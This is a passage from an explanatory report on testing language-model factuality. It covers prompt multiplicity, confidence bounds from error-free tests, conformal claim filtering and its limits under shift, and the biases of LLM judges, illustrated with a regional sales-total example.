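| Amount of order O5 | An amount is missing | North, 2,150 of 5,750 |
| Customer C3's region | The region of O3 and O5 is unknown | North, 2,150 of 3,950 |
| The quarter column | Nothing shows which orders are from Q3 | North, 4,150 of 8,200 |
| Amount of order O6 | South, 2,250 of 6,200 | Abstention |

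The last row is a control. O6 is a Q2 order, so a system that abstains there is abstaining whenever there is a gap, whether or not the gap matters. The removal must also be detectable. If the tester deletes O5 and renumbers the other orders, no system could detect that anything is missing.

### Answers that change with the prompt

Changing a prompt can alter many of a model's individual answers while its average accuracy stays the same. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and varied the prompts by shuffling the answer options or worked examples, or by paraphrasing the text. They measured ambiguity, the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt produced different answers.

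On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points between versions, but it changed its answer on 60.5% of the questions. This share, called ambiguity, was at least 50% for five of the six models that represent their families in the main results. The exception was Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had almost the same accuracy as Llama2-13B-Chat but an ambiguity of 31.0%.

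A question counts as ambiguous if even one version produces a different answer, so the figure can only rise as testers add versions. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also compute self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same answer, and call a question stable if this is at least 0.8. That threshold is too lenient for a sales total. A system that answers South for nine wordings out of ten and North for the other has a self-consistency of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so it would count as stable even though one wording in ten gets the wrong region.

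Stable answers can also be wrong. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, most of the models' errors stayed the same across prompts, so rewording alone would not have revealed them.

Many hallucination detectors rely on signs of uncertainty, such as low token probabilities or disagreement between repeated answers. Ganesh and colleagues tested four such detectors on three benchmarks. Average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 detector-benchmark pairs, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. The researchers conclude that these detectors measure consistency, not correctness. That is a little too strong, since scores showed some relation to correctness in those six pairs, but none of the detectors showed one on TruthfulQA.

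Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness in seven uncertainty-based detectors tested on two small models. When the researchers added a prompt inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of errors that the model repeated confidently in every version fell from 36% to 4%. Most of the errors that left this group were then classed as expressed uncertainty, which required a hedge in only one version. The detectors missed 50.4% of the confident errors that remained, compared with 34.2% before. A company should therefore test abstention with the prompt its system uses, and should not expect a detector to find the errors that remain.

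In tests by Ganesh and colleagues, retrieval reduced errors overall but added a source of inconsistency. Different wordings of a question often retrieved different documents, and with retrieval a model's answers varied on many questions it had always answered wrongly before. If the company's system retrieves five invoices, it might leave out O5 with one wording and O7 with another.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions and older open models, the newest from the Llama 3 family, and nobody checked that the automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems. They still show why testers should report how many questions a system answers correctly in every wording, as well as its average accuracy.

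### What a test without errors proves

Suppose the system answers n independent test questions without an error. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a system answers 300 questions without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is just under 1%. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would still answer all 300 correctly 4.9% of the time (0.99^300), which is within the 5% risk that 95% confidence allows. A single error would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

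| Limit on the error rate | Questions needed, all answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | about 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

If errors are independent, a system must get no more than one figure in 5,000 wrong for 99% of its 50-figure reports to be free of errors. Using generated tables makes it practical to create 15,000 test cases, but the system still has to run on all of them.

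The calculation requires independent cases. Ten rewordings of 30 questions give 300 answers, but if the rewordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, for which the limit is 9.5%. If developers correct the failures and run the same 300 questions again, a perfect score shows mainly that they corrected those failures. A perfect score is also weak evidence if developers tried many versions on the same test and kept one that passed. If 20 versions each have a 1% error rate and fail independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score on 300 questions is about 63%.

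The test questions must also be a random sample of the questions people will ask. Suppose 5% of the manager's questions involve refunds and the test contains none. The system could get every refund question wrong and up to 1% of the others, for an overall error rate of almost 6%, despite a perfect test score. A company can reduce this risk by sampling questions from its logs and testing each important type separately, with 300 cases for each type that needs a 1% limit. It has to sample again when people start asking new kinds of questions, and repeat the test after changing the model, prompt or search index.

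### Removing claims until an error rate is met

A test measures the error rate of a system as it stands. Conformal methods use test results to change the output, removing or withholding claims until a chosen error rate is met on average. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the version for written answers, which works as follows:

1. A model answers a question, and another prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
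2. A scoring program estimates how likely each claim is to be true.
3. People label the claims in n example answers as true or false. For each example, a program finds the lowest threshold above which every remaining claim is true.
4. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α. The program sorts the n thresholds and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For each new answer, the system removes every claim that scores below this threshold and merges the rest into a text.

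Suppose an example answer contains these claims, with made-up scores:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| South had the highest Q3 sales | 0.9 | Yes |
| North sold 2,150 | 0.8 | Yes |
| East sold 1,900 | 0.7 | No |
| The total was 6,200 | 0.6 | Yes |

The threshold for this example must be above 0.7 to remove the false claim about East, and that also removes the correct total.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new question and the n labelled examples is equally likely. The new answer's own threshold is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With nine examples and α = 0.2, the system uses the eighth-lowest threshold from the examples, and there is an 80% chance that the new answer's own threshold is no higher. In general, the probability that every remaining claim is true is at least 1 − α.

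The number of labelled examples limits how small α can be. With nine examples and α = 0.05, the formula gives the tenth threshold, but there are only nine, so the system would have to remove everything. With n labelled examples, α must be at least 1/(n + 1), so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 examples.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three tasks. They scored each claim by generating five more answers and counting how many contained it. On biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from roughly 25–30% to 80%. On questions people typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share from 78% to 93%. On competition mathematics, removing about a tenth raised it by about 15 points from around 75%.

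This score measures consistency, so a false claim that the model repeats every time scores high. Such claims in the labelled examples raise the threshold, so the guarantee still holds, but the system then removes many true claims too.

Removing claims also damages the text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* points out that earlier methods of removing claims often leave answers incomplete or unhelpful, and that having a language model repair the text can bring fabricated claims back. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for the final text assumes that merging the remaining claims doesn't add or remove any.

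When the answer is a total, the system must apply the filter to the total rather than to the individual claims used to compute it. If it removes an uncertain claim that order O5 was worth 450 before adding up the orders, the filter itself makes the total wrong. A filter also cannot restore an order that the model never mentioned.

### What happens when the examples no longer match

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models given a reference text to answer from. It compared thresholds based on 50 labelled examples from the same model with thresholds based on claims GPT-4 wrote for Mohri and Hashimoto's study. With the GPT-4 claims, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially at strict settings and on mathematics.

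Chen and colleagues then replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples as well restored factuality to the target, but left far more answers empty. An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claim, so a system can meet its target by returning empty answers. They therefore recommend reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and whether the remaining text still answers the question.

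Even a change in software settings can break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested a conformal method that answers multiple-choice questions with a set of options, which should include the correct one 90% of the time. For one combination of settings on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the sets included the correct option 90.2% of the time, averaged across eight small models, when calibration and testing used the same settings. When the same models were tested with a different temperature (which controls how random the output is) or numerical precision than in calibration, this coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case. In other experiments, coverage fell only slightly or exceeded the target, so a developer cannot predict the effect without measuring it.

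One remedy is to find a threshold for every combination of settings and always use the most cautious one. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this keeps the guarantee for each of those combinations, though it makes the sets of options larger. The guarantee does not cover untested settings.

### An average is not a promise about each answer

A conformal bound holds on average over questions and over possible sets of labelled examples, so a company that labels one small set can still get a threshold that is too low. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the results averaged close to the target but had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers.

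An average over all questions can hide a high error rate on one type of question. Suppose 80% of the company's questions ask for the amount of one order, and the system answers 99% of them correctly. The other 20% ask for totals, and it answers only 54% of those correctly. The overall accuracy is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%, so the system meets a 90% target, but the manager who asks for regional totals gets a wrong answer almost half the time. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) likewise warns that a single threshold can be too lax for hard prompts and too strict for easy ones.

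In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as each type of medical question. Their method sorts claims by their estimated probability of being true and keeps adding claims while the product of their probabilities stays above the threshold. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the products are 0.95, 0.855 and 0.513, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first two claims. They report that the method meets its target within groups and keeps substantially more claims than earlier methods.

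This gives the manager a bound for questions about totals, provided the company has labelled enough of them. The bound is an average over those questions, and a question about a table with thousands of orders may be much harder than one about a table with seven. Noh and colleagues note that no method can give an exact guarantee for each document without assumptions about how the data are distributed. The manager therefore cannot use the bound to determine whether "South, with 2,250" is one of the correct answers.

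### Language models as judges

When an answer is free text, testers often use another language model to judge whether it is correct. Ganesh and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, partly because these judges make errors, have biases, and may change their verdicts when the prompt changes. They cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that language models favour their own output.

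Human labels can also be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies, so they checked the claims themselves using Google.

A judge's mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Let e be the system's true error rate, s the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of correct answers that it also rejects. The judge then reports an error rate of

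e · s + (1 − e) · f

For e = 1%, s = 90% and f = 5%, this is about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. A tester who knows s and f can solve for e, but a small mistake in f has a large effect: if the tester believes f is 4%, the corrected estimate is 2.2%, more than double the true rate. The judge in the HalluHard benchmark disagreed with human annotators on about 12% of its decisions about whether a source supported a claim, which is enough disagreement to make it hard to tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one.

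A judge that misses errors can also make a bad system look perfect. If it rejects only half of the wrong answers, 300 acceptances in a row limit the error rate to about 2%, not 1%. If it overlooks the same orders as the system, those acceptances set no useful limit. Testers can check for this by planting errors in correct answers, for example by changing "South, 2,250 of 6,200" to "North, 2,150 of 5,750", and counting how many the judge catches. They should also have people review a random sample of the answers it accepted, since reviewing only the rejected ones cannot reveal the errors it missed.

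These mistakes carry over to conformal methods. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof works with any definition of a true claim, including an automatic checker's verdict. If a language model labels the examples, the bound limits how often that model would find a false claim in the output, which may be less often than a person would. For this reason, Chen and colleagues, who used a small model, gpt-5-nano, to label claims in their experiments, compared its labels with human ones.

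If the system returns the region and the sales totals as separate fields, the company can use an ordinary program to compare them with the known answers. The company then needs a judge only for the surrounding text, such as an explanation of why South came first.
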